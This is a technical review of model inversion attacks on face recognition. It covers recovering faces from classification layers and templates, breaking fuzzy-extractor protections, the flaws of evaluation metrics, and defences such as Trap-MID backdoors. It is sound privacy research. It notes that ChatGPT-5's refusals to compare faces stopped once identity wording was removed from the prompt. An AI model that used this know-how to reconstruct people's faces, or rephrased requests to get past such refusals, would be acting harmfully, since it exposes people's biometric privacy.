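Publishing an ArcFace classification layer is much like publishing a template for everyone in the training set, because each column is close to the average of one person's embeddings. This is a result of the training update, which is essentially the rule that made the 2015 attack on softmax regression work, with embeddings in place of photographs. A person's own photographs pull the column towards their embeddings, and other people's photographs push it away, mostly those that the model confuses with that person. ArcFace's margin changes the strength of each pull but not its direction. Once training settles, the column points roughly along a weighted average of the person's own embeddings, with more weight on photographs that are difficult to classify.

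Deng and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The angle between a column and the middle of the person's embeddings averaged 14 degrees, a similarity of 0.97. Training photographs ended up about 30 degrees from their column, a similarity of 0.87, so a recognition system with a threshold of 0.4 would accept them if someone enrolled the column as a template. The column is close enough to the middle of the person's embeddings that Öztürk and Marcel use the average of those embeddings when they have no column.

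The angles suggest, but do not prove, that an attacker could reconstruct a face from a column as well as from an ordinary template. A column might work better than a template made from one photograph, since MS1MV3 has about 55 photographs per person and averaging over them would remove some effects of pose and lighting.

The columns are not labeled with people's names, but an attacker with a photograph of someone can compare its embedding with all 93,000 columns in well under a second. A close match would suggest that the person was in the training data and would show which column is theirs.

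### Learning to turn templates into faces

Template inversion starts from an embedding $t$ and looks for a face with nearly the same embedding. One way is to train a network that converts any template into a face. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space*, used StyleGAN3 as the generator and kept its picture-making part fixed. They trained only a small two-layer network that turns a template and some random noise into an intermediate code $w$. For a training photograph $I$ with reconstruction $\hat I$, the loss is

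$$L=\|I-\hat I\|^2+\|F(I)-F(\hat I)\|^2$$

where $F$ is the backbone. The first term compares pixels and the second compares embeddings. With white-box access, the gradient of the second term passes back through the backbone and the generator to the small network. Another network, the critic, penalises codes that differ from those StyleGAN normally produces. Training used FFHQ photographs without identity labels.

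An attack counted as successful if a recognition system accepted the reconstruction as the enrolled person, at a threshold that lets in one impostor in 1,000. For ArcFace templates, the success rate was 92.38% on MOBIO, a collection of faces recorded with phones, and 86.82% on LFW. Without the critic, the LFW rate fell to 0.02%, because the codes no longer produced faces. Without the embedding term, the rate was 0.07%, and without the pixel term, it was 80.74%.

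Systems with other backbones also accepted reconstructions from the same templates, at rates from 36.40% to 74.20% on LFW. These rates partly reflect the systems' own errors, since the system with the lowest rate accepted only 72.77% of genuine pairs at the same threshold. A version of the attack that did not use the target's parameters failed for some older people and some people with dark skin, which the researchers attribute to bias in the networks' training datasets.

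A year later, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, reduced the training needed for the same task to seconds. They started from Arc2Face, a generator that other researchers had trained on 42 million images to produce faces from one backbone's embeddings. To use it with another backbone, they ran the same photographs through both backbones and fitted a single linear layer to convert the second backbone's embeddings into the first's. This works because different face recognition models arrange faces similarly in their embedding spaces.

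With 600 photographs, the layer took 0.38 seconds to train and gave a success rate of 90.78% for ArcFace templates on LFW, about the same as the best earlier method in the comparison. With 60,000 photographs, the rate was 95.71%. The reconstructions sometimes showed the wrong age or ethnicity, and the method worked less well on extreme poses and expressions.

The adapter needs only black-box access, so the parameters of the backbone are no longer essential for inverting its templates.

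### Template inversion without training

White-box access also allows a direct search for each face, with no network to train for each backbone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, the current version of the paper that first appeared as *DiffUMI*, search the latent space of an ordinary diffusion model trained on celebrity photographs. Starting from a random code $z$, they look for a small change $\delta$ that solves

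$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;S\big(F(G(z+\delta)),\,t\big)$$

where $S$ is cosine similarity. The limit on $\delta$ is needed because a diffusion model expects codes that look like pure random noise. If the search moves too far from that, the denoising steps turn the deviation into halos and patches. With the usual limit of 35, the search can change a code by about 8% of its typical length of 443.

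The attack first prepares 1,000 codes that pass a statistical test for randomness and produce a clearly detectable face. Only 0.06% of random codes qualify, so this takes 2.7 hours, but the attacker can reuse the codes against any backbone. For each template, the attack picks the three codes whose faces have embeddings most similar to it and improves them one after another, for up to 100 steps each. It stops when the similarity reaches 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the backbone, which is about the highest similarity between two real photographs of the same person. Wang and colleagues say this avoids overfitting to the attacked model. In their test, however, the main benefit of stopping early was that it roughly halved the time, while accuracy fell slightly, from 85.31% to 84.42%.

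They compared each reconstruction with other photographs of the same person, using four face models, to check that it shows the person and does not merely match according to the attacked backbone. The published figures average all four models, including the attacked one. For templates from LFW, the last column gives a stricter measure that leaves out the attacked model.

| Attacked model | Average over all four models | Average over the other three |
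|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| DCTDP | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| PartialFace | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| FaceNet | 74.5% | 66.5% |

DCTDP and PartialFace are recent models designed to resist inversion, but FaceNet, the oldest of the four, resisted it best. The strongest earlier attack that needed no training for each backbone averaged 79.2% against ArcFace. A method that trained its own generator for 1.5 days on two data-centre graphics cards reached 95.0%, marginally better than DiffMI, but its pictures were small and blurry. DiffMI took between 98 and 256 seconds per face.

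Ten volunteers also judged reconstructions from PartialFace embeddings. They picked the matching person from three candidates about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The diffusion model's training data contributed little, since only eight of the 100 people from LFW appeared in it.

In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, a separate group, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), later tested DiffMI and three other attacks. Depending on the attack, 67% to 100% of embeddings from two face recognition models could be inverted. The test for success was lenient, accepting a similarity of about 0.11, the same score as the stranger rejected in the first section's worked example. Even by this measure, the attacks scored close to zero on CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, four general image encoders not trained to tell people apart.

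The general encoders are also poor at recognising faces. At a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings accepted at most 20% of genuine pairs from CelebA, compared with 94% for ArcFace. So the training that makes an embedding useful for recognition probably also makes it invertible. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that a system that is very good at matching identities may be inherently vulnerable.

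### When template inversion reveals a training face

Wang and colleagues do not assume that the people they reconstruct were in the backbone's training data. Their high success rates therefore do not show that the backbone memorised anyone. Someone who steals a backbone but has no templates cannot use DiffMI to find out who was in the training set.

The reconstructed face is a training face if the template belongs to a training identity. This can happen when a vendor fine-tunes the backbone on its customers' photographs and also enrols those customers. It would also happen if an attacker inverted the columns of a leaked ArcFace classification layer, which has one column per training identity. The attacker could then target a chosen column directly, without using the softmax probabilities whose vanishing gradients limit other attacks.

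### Protecting the templates

The main defence is to store data that lets the system recognise a person but does not let an attacker recover the embedding. Encryption is not enough if the key leaks along with the database. Websites avoid this problem for passwords by storing only a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. But two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same embedding, and even a tiny difference changes a hash completely.

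A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that tolerates such differences. The usual design picks a random point on a grid, or lattice, and openly stores its offset from the embedding together with a hash. Facial-FE, a scheme for face embeddings, uses the nearest grid point instead. Suppose an embedding were a single number, 23, and the grid points were the multiples of 10. The nearest grid point is 20, so the system stores the offset −3 and a hash of 23. A later photograph gives 24. Adding the offset gives 21, which rounds to 20, and subtracting the offset recovers 23, so the hashes match.

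The weakness is the offset, which reveals that the original number ends in 3. If nearly all embedding values lie between −5 and 5, the grid point is almost always 0 and the offset equals the original number. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) exploited this weakness in Facial-FE. Their attack, PIPE, trains a diffusion model to draw faces from the offsets. The attacker has a leaked database and can query the system, but does not need the backbone's parameters.

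PIPE succeeded for at least 99.3% of faces when Facial-FE used one of its lattices, and for 61.6% to 65.1% when it used a denser one. Choosing the lattice point at random limited an earlier attack's success rate to 0.8%, but PIPE's was still 61.4% to 66.5%. The earlier attack's low success rate was therefore not evidence that the template was safe.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a replacement, Snapper-FE, that stores no offset. It divides the embedding into 21 blocks, rounds each to a lattice point, and stores only a hash of each point and the key used to compute it. The system accepts a new photograph if at least four of the 21 hashes match. PIPE and three older attacks did no better against it than random guessing.

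This makes the system less accurate. On CelebA, the share of genuine pairs that it accepted fell from 91.1% to 83.5%, and the false acceptance rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. A majority vote over several photographs improved these to over 92% and under 2%. That might be tolerable as one of several login checks, but researchers usually test face recognition at a much lower false acceptance rate of one in 10,000.

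Snapper-FE's security proof assumes that each block of a real face's embedding is hard to guess, but Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring this to future work. The 4% false acceptance rate suggests that the assumption fails at the published settings. If 4% of pairs of strangers match in at least four blocks, strangers match in at least 0.16 blocks on average, so at least one of the 21 blocks must match in at least 0.8% of pairs. The most common lattice point for that block must then occur in at least 0.8% of faces. This leaves at most about seven bits of uncertainty, while the proof requires more than 30 for Snapper-FE's hash length.

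An attacker with the leaked keys could hash the blocks of many public faces and use any matches to recover parts of the embedding. The paper's inversion tests did not include this adaptive attack, so they are weak evidence that Snapper-FE would withstand it.

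## How to tell whether a reconstruction succeeded

An attacker who reconstructs a training face usually has no photograph to compare it with. Researchers do, but one experiment can produce thousands of pictures, too many to check by eye, so they usually use another neural network to check them. The published attack accuracies are therefore only as reliable as that network.

### The evaluation model

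In early studies, researchers mostly judged reconstructions by eye. Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced attack accuracy in *The Secret Revealer*, and nearly every later study reports it. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation model, trained to recognize the same people as the target model, identifies as the intended person. Testing the reconstructions on the target model itself would be uninformative, because the attack has already searched for images that the target model identifies as that person.

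The evaluation model therefore has a different architecture from the target model, and should be very accurate. Zhang, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M on the target's training identities, and it reached 96% accuracy. Struppek and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on the same photographs as their target models. It correctly identified 96.20% of the FaceScrub photographs held back from training.

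These accuracies are for real photographs of the training identities. Reconstructions differ from real photographs because an optimiser has adjusted them to suit a similar classifier. The evaluation model also has no output for "none of these people", so it always assigns one of FaceScrub's 530 names, even to a picture of a stranger. The test does not take the model's confidence into account.

Research groups often reuse each other's evaluation models. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), for example, used models from the PPA and KED-MI projects. This makes scores easier to compare, but any weakness in one evaluation model then affects many papers. Scores can depend heavily on the evaluation model. When Smith and colleagues scored the same PPA reconstructions with one trained to resist altered pictures, attack accuracy on FaceScrub fell from 82.3% to 46.3%.

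### Feature distances and FID

Many studies also report how close a reconstruction $\hat x$ comes to the person's real photographs $x_1,\dots,x_k$. Comparing pixels is of little use, since a good likeness with the head slightly turned would score badly. Researchers instead compare features $\phi$, usually the signals in the evaluation model's second-to-last layer, and take the nearest photograph:

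$$d(\hat x)=\min_i\|\phi(\hat x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2$$

This measure is closely tied to attack accuracy because both use the same network. A picture that the evaluation model wrongly accepts tends to have features close to the right person's. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the two measures are correlated, and computes the distance only for pictures that the evaluation model accepts. This makes comparisons between attacks fairer but relies even more on the evaluation model.

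The distances also need a comparable baseline. Struppek and colleagues found that two FaceScrub photographs of the same person were 168 apart on average. In the same features, KED-MI's reconstructions were 158 from the person's nearest photograph, although the evaluation model accepted only 5.7% of them. The reconstructions appear closer than real photographs only because the baseline averages over all of a person's photographs, while the attack's figure uses the distance to the nearest of about 64.

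Distances from a separate face recognition model are more informative. Struppek and colleagues used FaceNet, which was trained on a different collection and gives squared distances from 0 to 4. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) puts the limit for two pictures of the same person at about 1.0 to 1.1. Real FaceScrub photographs of the same person averaged 0.63. PPA's reconstructions from an 18-layer network averaged 0.69, again to the nearest photograph, and KED-MI's averaged 1.44. FaceNet would therefore probably match a typical PPA reconstruction to the right person, but not a typical KED-MI one.

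Another common measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares all the reconstructions with all the training photographs. A general image network turns every picture into a list of features. If the two sets of features have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$ (which describe how the features vary together), then

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

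where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the photographs had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the reconstructions had 4 and 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2.

FID measures realism and variety but not identity, so swapping all the names on the reconstructions would leave it unchanged. When Struppek and colleagues added a loss that favoured realistic pictures, FID improved slightly, from 46.30 to 45.64, while attack accuracy fell by more than 14 points. Chen and colleagues compute FID only on reconstructions that the evaluation model accepts. Struppek and colleagues object that an attack with few successes could then get a good FID. They also point out that an attacker needs only one good likeness, not pictures of the person at every age and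 in every light.

### Asking people

Human judgement is closest to what matters for privacy, but many studies ask people only which attack is better. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), online workers saw five photographs of a person and one reconstruction from each of two attacks. They preferred the new attack's picture 64.30% of the time, but they had to choose one even if neither looked like the person.

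In a study for *MIBench* (2024), a collection of tools for comparing attacks, 160 participants chose the three reconstructions most similar to a person's photographs. They selected 56.4% of PPA's pictures, 41.9% of IF-GMI's and 3.5% of GMI's. This is good evidence that PPA's faces resemble the person more closely than GMI's, but it doesn't show how many would let someone recognise the person.

In a few studies, participants judge directly whether two pictures show the same person. Wang and colleagues asked their ten volunteers this question and also had them pick the person from several candidates. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) used the same question with thousands of participants to evaluate attacks on models that process both pictures and text. Across its datasets, one of which contained dogs, participants recognised the right identity in 53.42% to 61.21% of the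 reconstructions.

### Why a failed reconstruction can pass

Ho and colleagues explain how the conventional test can accept a picture of the wrong person. To classify its training photographs, the target model only needs features that separate each person from the others in the training set. If just one of 530 people has heavy eyebrows and a narrow chin, the model might classify a stranger with both as that person with high confidence. An attack searches for images that the model classifies with high confidence, so it can produce a picture of such a stranger. Struppek and colleagues had warned in 2022 that using a generator does not prevent this, and gave examples that scored close to 1 on the target model without looking like the target person.

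Researchers have found that adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, often also work on other models trained on similar data for the same task, even if those models have a different architecture. The evaluation model was trained on the same private photographs to choose between the same people, so it is likely to repeat the target model's mistake.

Ho and colleagues emphasise that such pictures meet the definition of a Type I adversarial example. That alone proves little, because the definition covers every picture that a model wrongly accepts, including one of an ordinary lookalike. Experiments are needed to find out how often the evaluation model makes the same mistakes.

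To measure this, the researchers ran PPA against an 18-layer FaceScrub classifier and kept only the reconstructions that did not show the intended person. The Inception-v3 evaluation model classified 89.04% of these failures as the intended person. MaxViT, a transformer-based evaluation model with a very different design, did so for 73.95%. For comparison, the researchers took the same number of random FFHQ photographs and gave each a random FaceScrub name. Inception-v3 assigned the matching name to only 0.94% of these photographs, and MaxViT to 0.22%. With PLG-MI on CelebA, the rates were 97.55% for failed reconstructions and zero for random faces.

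The experiment is strong evidence that the target model's errors carry over to the evaluation model, but weaker evidence about why. A name picked at random from 530 would match any given answer about 0.19% of the time, so this baseline is very easy to beat. The failed reconstructions were also faces that the target model had scored as similar to the person. A fairer comparison would use unaltered photographs of strangers whom the target model misidentifies as that person. If the evaluation model accepted those nearly as often, ordinary resemblance could explain most of the effect. Attack accuracy would be too high in either case, because the pictures still show the wrong person.

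One remedy is to train the evaluation model on different data. Shumaker and colleagues do this in their test for military classifiers, but they worked with everyday objects and vehicles, where any photograph of a tank can serve as an example of its class. For faces, researchers would need other photographs of the same people, and the evaluation model would still have learned the same task as the target model.

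### A multimodal language model as the judge

Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation model with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that also accepts images. It had not been trained specifically to name the people in the private dataset. In each query, they showed it a reconstruction next to four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether the images showed the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. At about $0.0003 per query, checking 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

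They applied this test to 27 setups, which combined five attacks with various target models and datasets. Four of the setups included a defence, and one involved dog breeds. The evaluation models accepted more than 90% of the reconstructions in several setups, but Gemini accepted fewer than 80% in every setup.

For PPA against the 18-layer FaceScrub classifier, Gemini judged 28.37% of the reconstructions to be true likenesses. The conventional evaluation model accepted 94.58% of those (the true-positive rate) and 90.09% of the rest (the false-positive rate). Its attack accuracy should therefore be

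$$0.2837\times0.9458+0.7163\times0.9009\approx0.2683+0.6453=0.9136$$

or 91.36%. The reported figure is 91.39%. The small difference probably comes from a misprint, since the paper gives the share of likenesses that the evaluation model rejected as 5.32%, which implies a true-positive rate of 94.68%. With that number, the sum is exactly 91.39%.

Out of 1,000 reconstructions, the evaluation model would accept about 914, and about 645 of these would show the wrong person. Passing this conventional test raises the chance that a reconstruction is a true likeness only from 28.4% to 29.4%. In one of the CelebA setups, the evaluation model accepted failures slightly more often than true likenesses (90.70% compared with 89.99%).

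The two tests can also rank models differently. By the conventional test, PPA did worse on a MaxViT target than on the 18-layer network (79.48% versus 91.39%), but Gemini accepted slightly more of the MaxViT reconstructions (30.19% versus 28.37%). The same happened with two defences for a 101-layer network. Attack accuracy was lower with TL than with RoLSS (34.17% versus 43.47%), but Gemini accepted more of the TL reconstructions (25.09% versus 19.46%).

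These numbers don't show which test is wrong. If Gemini's answers were random, the evaluation model would accept the same share of the reconstructions Gemini called likenesses as of those it called failures, and the two shares were nearly equal. The case for the new test depends on how well Gemini can compare faces.

### Testing the judge

On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini recognised 93.84% of matching people and wrongly accepted 4.41% of non-matching ones. On CelebA, the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. These results are poor by the standards of face recognition, where researchers usually set the false acceptance rate at one in 10,000 or lower. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) likewise found that open multimodal models perform worse than specialised ones when high precision matters. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal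 LLMs* (2026) reports error rates of about 35% for two small open models on RFW, a harder set of face pairs. Neither paper's result applies directly to Gemini, but both are reasons not to assume that a capable general model can compare faces well.

ChatGPT-5 often refused to judge whether two faces matched, declining to answer for nearly 80% of matching pairs and 77% of non-matching ones. After the researchers removed the wording about identity from the prompt, refusals fell to below 2%, and the model did about as well as Gemini. The result for PPA changed little with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5, which accepted 29.08% of the reconstructions. Rewording the question moved Gemini 2.0's result by about three points.

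Reconstructions could still be harder to judge than photographs, so Ho and colleagues also compared Gemini's judgments of reconstructions with people's. Four participants judged each of 300 reconstructions from ten setups, and the comparison used the 215 on which at least three of the four agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people considered likenesses, but also 22.88% of those that people rejected, which is about five times its error rate on real FaceScrub photographs. Gemini would probably have agreed with people less often if the other 85 reconstructions had been included, because people were split on those.

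The percentages are consistent with a sample of 62 likenesses and 153 failures. If that was the sample, Gemini accepted 94 of the 215 pictures (44%), while people accepted 62 (29%), so in this sample the new test also overstated how well the attacks worked.

If Gemini accepts a share $s$ of true likenesses and a share $f$ of failures, and says yes to a share $q$ of all reconstructions, the true share of likenesses is

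$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For PPA on the 18-layer network, this would reduce the 28.37% to (28.37 − 22.88) / (95.16 − 22.88), or about 8%. This estimate is too rough to rely on because $f$ clearly varies between setups. In one setup, Gemini accepted only 1.56% of all the reconstructions.

The paper also compares the two tests directly against human judgement. Gemini wrongly accepted 15.13% of failed reconstructions, while the conventional evaluation model wrongly accepted 43.70%, which supports the claim that the new test is better. But 43.70% is near the bottom of the 41% to 99% range that Ho and colleagues report for undefended models using Gemini's labels, so the headline figures may exaggerate how often the conventional test fails.

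The FaceNet distances are harder to reconcile with Gemini's answers, since they suggest that a typical PPA reconstruction is close enough to pass as the same person. But FaceNet was trained on a task similar to the target model's, so it could make the same mistakes, and measuring only to the nearest photograph makes a match easier. Running FaceNet on the pictures that people rejected would help show whether its distances are misleading. Given the human comparison, 91% is probably much too high for PPA, but the true figure is uncertain.

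### How much the generator's training photographs matter

Gemini accepted far more reconstructions in some CelebA setups, up to 79.93%. The generator in these setups had also trained on CelebA, so it may have already learned those faces in training. The table compares generators trained on different photographs.

| Attack and target model | Private photographs | Generator's photographs | Accepted by evaluation model | Accepted by Gemini |
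|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.07% | 55.27% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 73.13% | 69.53% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% |
| PPA, 18 layers | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
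| IF-GMI, 18 layers | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI, 18 layers | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |

Researchers split CelebA by person, so the generator should not have been trained on photographs of anyone in the private set. Chen and colleagues also compared their reconstructions with the most similar public photographs and concluded that the attack did not simply reproduce them. The public and private photographs still share a style, including the cropping, and nearly everyone in both sets is a celebrity.

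Training the generator on photographs from FFHQ instead of CelebA lowered Gemini's acceptance rate by 25 to 35 points in all seven of Ho and colleagues' comparisons. For LOMMA on VGG16, this drop accounts for nearly half of the 52-point gap between its best result and PPA's. The FFHQ results better represent a real attack on a private collection, because an attacker would rarely have other photographs from the same source.

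The rest of the gap must come from other differences, since the setups also use different attacks, target models and private photographs. Resolution may matter, because the CelebA attacks work with small pictures, often 64 by 64 pixels, while PPA produces large, detailed ones. A small picture has fewer details that could look wrong, so Gemini may accept it more easily. Gemini's error rate is also higher on real CelebA photographs, but not by enough to explain much of the gap.

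With a generator trained on the artworks in MetFaces, IF-GMI still reached 72.50% on the conventional test, but Gemini accepted only 1.56% of its pictures. Some of these rejections may be due more to the painted style than to the face. People can recognise someone in a painted portrait, so Gemini's figure could understate how much the pictures reveal.

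## Training models to resist inversion

The simplest defences against inversion change what a model returns. A server can round its confidence scores, add noise to them, or report only the best match. Rounding was enough to stop Fredrikson and colleagues' black-box attack in 2015. Someone who has the parameters can skip these steps, because they happen after the network has computed its answer.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, tested a more elaborate defence of this kind. Their system adds random noise to many copies of each photograph, classifies them all and combines the results into one label. A small change to the photograph then rarely changes the label, so an attacker learns little by making such changes. The defence cut the success rate of a black-box attack on a face classifier from 73% to 4%. But it does not retrain the network, so a white-box attacker can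 run the network without the noise or the combining.

Protection against white-box attacks therefore has to be in the weights. Even this may not be enough, since the attacker can also rescale a stolen model's outputs, compute its gradients by a different rule or train it further.

### Limiting what the model learns from each photograph

Several defences try to keep unnecessary details of the training photographs out of the model. Mutual information defence (MID) adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

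$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is a photograph and $Z$ is the signal in a layer near the end of the network. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $X$. The network can lower the penalty by discarding details that do not help identify the person. Computing $I$ exactly is impractical for a large network, so MID uses an approximation.

Bilateral dependency optimisation (BiDO) applies a similar idea to several layers $Z_j$ and adds a reward for keeping information about the label $Y$:

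$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_x\sum_j\text{HSIC}(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\sum_j\text{HSIC}(Z_j,Y)$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence. It is high when photographs that resemble each other also produce similar signals. The usual weights are 0.05 for $\lambda_x$ and 0.5 for $\lambda_y$.

TL-DMI, a defence based on transfer learning, starts from a network trained on public images. The developer freezes its early layers, usually the first six of a residual network, and trains only the later ones on the private photographs, so fewer parameters depend on private faces.

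MIDRE erases a random part of each training photograph, so the model rarely trains on a complete face. Its developers argue that the features the model learns will then match an attack's reconstructions less closely.

Mixup blends two training photographs and their labels. Developers commonly use it to improve accuracy, but it may also hinder inversion. For photographs $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the model trains on

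$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, every pixel is 70% from the first photograph and 30% from the second, and the model should give the two people probabilities of 70% and 30%. Training draws a new $\lambda$ for each blend from a beta distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. The photograph with the smaller share makes up at least a fifth of the blend about 35% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.4, and about 85% of the time when $\alpha$ is 2.5.

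### Obstructing the attacker's search

Other defences leave the information in the model and try to make the attacker's gradients less useful. Negative label smoothing, which an attacker can use as a loss, is also a way for the developer to train the model. For $C$ training identities and a photograph of person $y$, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{C}q_j\log p_j,\qquad q_y=1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C},\qquad q_j=\frac{\alpha}{C}\ \text{ for } j\neq y$$

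where $p_j$ is the model's probability for person $j$ and $\alpha$ is negative. No probability can reach these targets, because they are above 1 for the right person and below zero for everyone else. The loss keeps falling as the other probabilities approach zero, so training makes the model extremely confident. An attack can then reach nearly full confidence early, where its gradient is weak.

RoLSS removes one of a residual network's shortcuts, or skip connections. If a block of layers computes $F(h)$ from a signal $h$, its output and slope are

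$$h'=F(h)+k\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial h'}{\partial h}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}+k\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In an ordinary network $k$ is 1, so the gradient always has a direct path back through the block. RoLSS sets $k$ to 0 in the last stage of the network, and a milder version, RoLSS-SSF, sets it to 0.2.

In Trap-MID, the developer trains the model to assign a chosen label to any picture that contains a certain trigger pattern. The trigger is easier to find than a face, so an attack that maximises confidence may reproduce it instead of the person's features. The trained response is a backdoor, like the ones used as watermarks, and someone who recovers a trigger could use it to impersonate the person whose label it produces.

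### Two changes to the attack

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tested these defences against their two modified versions of PPA, which use plain or negatively smoothed cross-entropy and ten times the original learning rate. They did not change the generator or the target models.

The tests also covered adversarial training, in which the model learns from pictures altered to fool it, and anti-adversarial training, which does the reverse. The table gives results for 152-layer residual networks. "Adapted" is the highest attack accuracy achieved by standard PPA or either of its two modified versions.

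| Training method | FaceScrub: test accuracy | Standard PPA | Adapted | CelebA: test accuracy | Standard PPA | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
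| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 41.5% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 74.8% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
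| Anti-adversarial | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 81.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

On FaceScrub, the adapted attack raised accuracy from 10.5% to 69.2% against negative label smoothing, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID. Standard PPA reached 82.3% against a model with no defence. The attacker would not need to know which defence the developer had used, because the negatively smoothed version of the attack alone beat standard PPA on 25 of the 26 models in the table.

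Most defences still had some effect, but their performance varied between datasets. MID protected well on FaceScrub without reducing accuracy, but on CelebA it leaked more than the undefended model. RoLSS looks excellent on CelebA only because the model's test accuracy had fallen to 53.7%. Negative label smoothing still protected this network on CelebA, but with DenseNet-169, another common design, adapted attack accuracy was 61.1%, close to the undefended model's 67.4%.

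Some developers had tried to anticipate such attacks. Struppek and colleagues had tested negative label smoothing against attacks that used a higher learning rate or cross-entropy, but never both together. Trap-MID had tested attackers who knew about the trapdoors.

Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, the attack that also searches a generator's intermediate signals, but the changes helped against only three defences. Attack accuracy against negative label smoothing rose from 8.7% to 53.2%, and RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF leaked slightly more. Against the other defences, the original version did at least as well. The original IF-GMI also scored 77.4% against MIDRE on FaceScrub, more than the adapted PPA, so the adapted scores in the table are not upper limits on what an attacker could achieve.

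### Why attack accuracy can be both too high and too low

Smith and colleagues adversarially trained a second evaluation model so that it relied more on visible facial features. When they scored the same reconstructions with this model instead of the first, standard PPA's score against the undefended FaceScrub model fell by nearly half. The score for the target model with stronger adversarial training rose from 43.0% to 90.1%.

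The drop fits Ho and colleagues' finding that the conventional evaluator accepts many pictures of the wrong person. The rise can also be consistent with that finding, because an evaluator can reject good likenesses too. If 90% of an attack's reconstructions are good, but the evaluator recognises only 45% of those and accepts 25% of the bad ones, the score is 43%, less than half the true rate.

An ordinary target model and an ordinary evaluator probably rely on many of the same cues that people cannot see, so the evaluator can accept a reconstruction that has those cues but doesn't look like the person. An adversarially trained target relies more on visible features, so its reconstructions may look like the person but lack the cues that the evaluator relies on.

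The 90.1% could be inflated too, because the evaluator and the target were both adversarially trained and may make the same mistakes. The FaceNet distances are mixed evidence. Reconstructions from the model with weaker adversarial training were closer to the real photographs than those from the undefended model (0.758 compared with 0.806), but those from the model with stronger adversarial training were further away (0.849). Human judges could settle the question.

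The main result about adaptive attacks does not depend on the choice of evaluator. With the adversarially trained evaluator, adapting the attack still raised its accuracy from 6.9% to 47.6% against negative label smoothing and from 23.2% to 65.5% against Trap-MID.

### False confidence about strangers

A month later, Zhang and colleagues found that BiDO, MIDRE and negative label smoothing all have the side effect of making a classifier more confident about people it wasn't trained on. Given photographs of such people, an undefended model assigned an average probability of 0.42 to the best match among the people it was trained to recognize. The average was 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative label smoothing.

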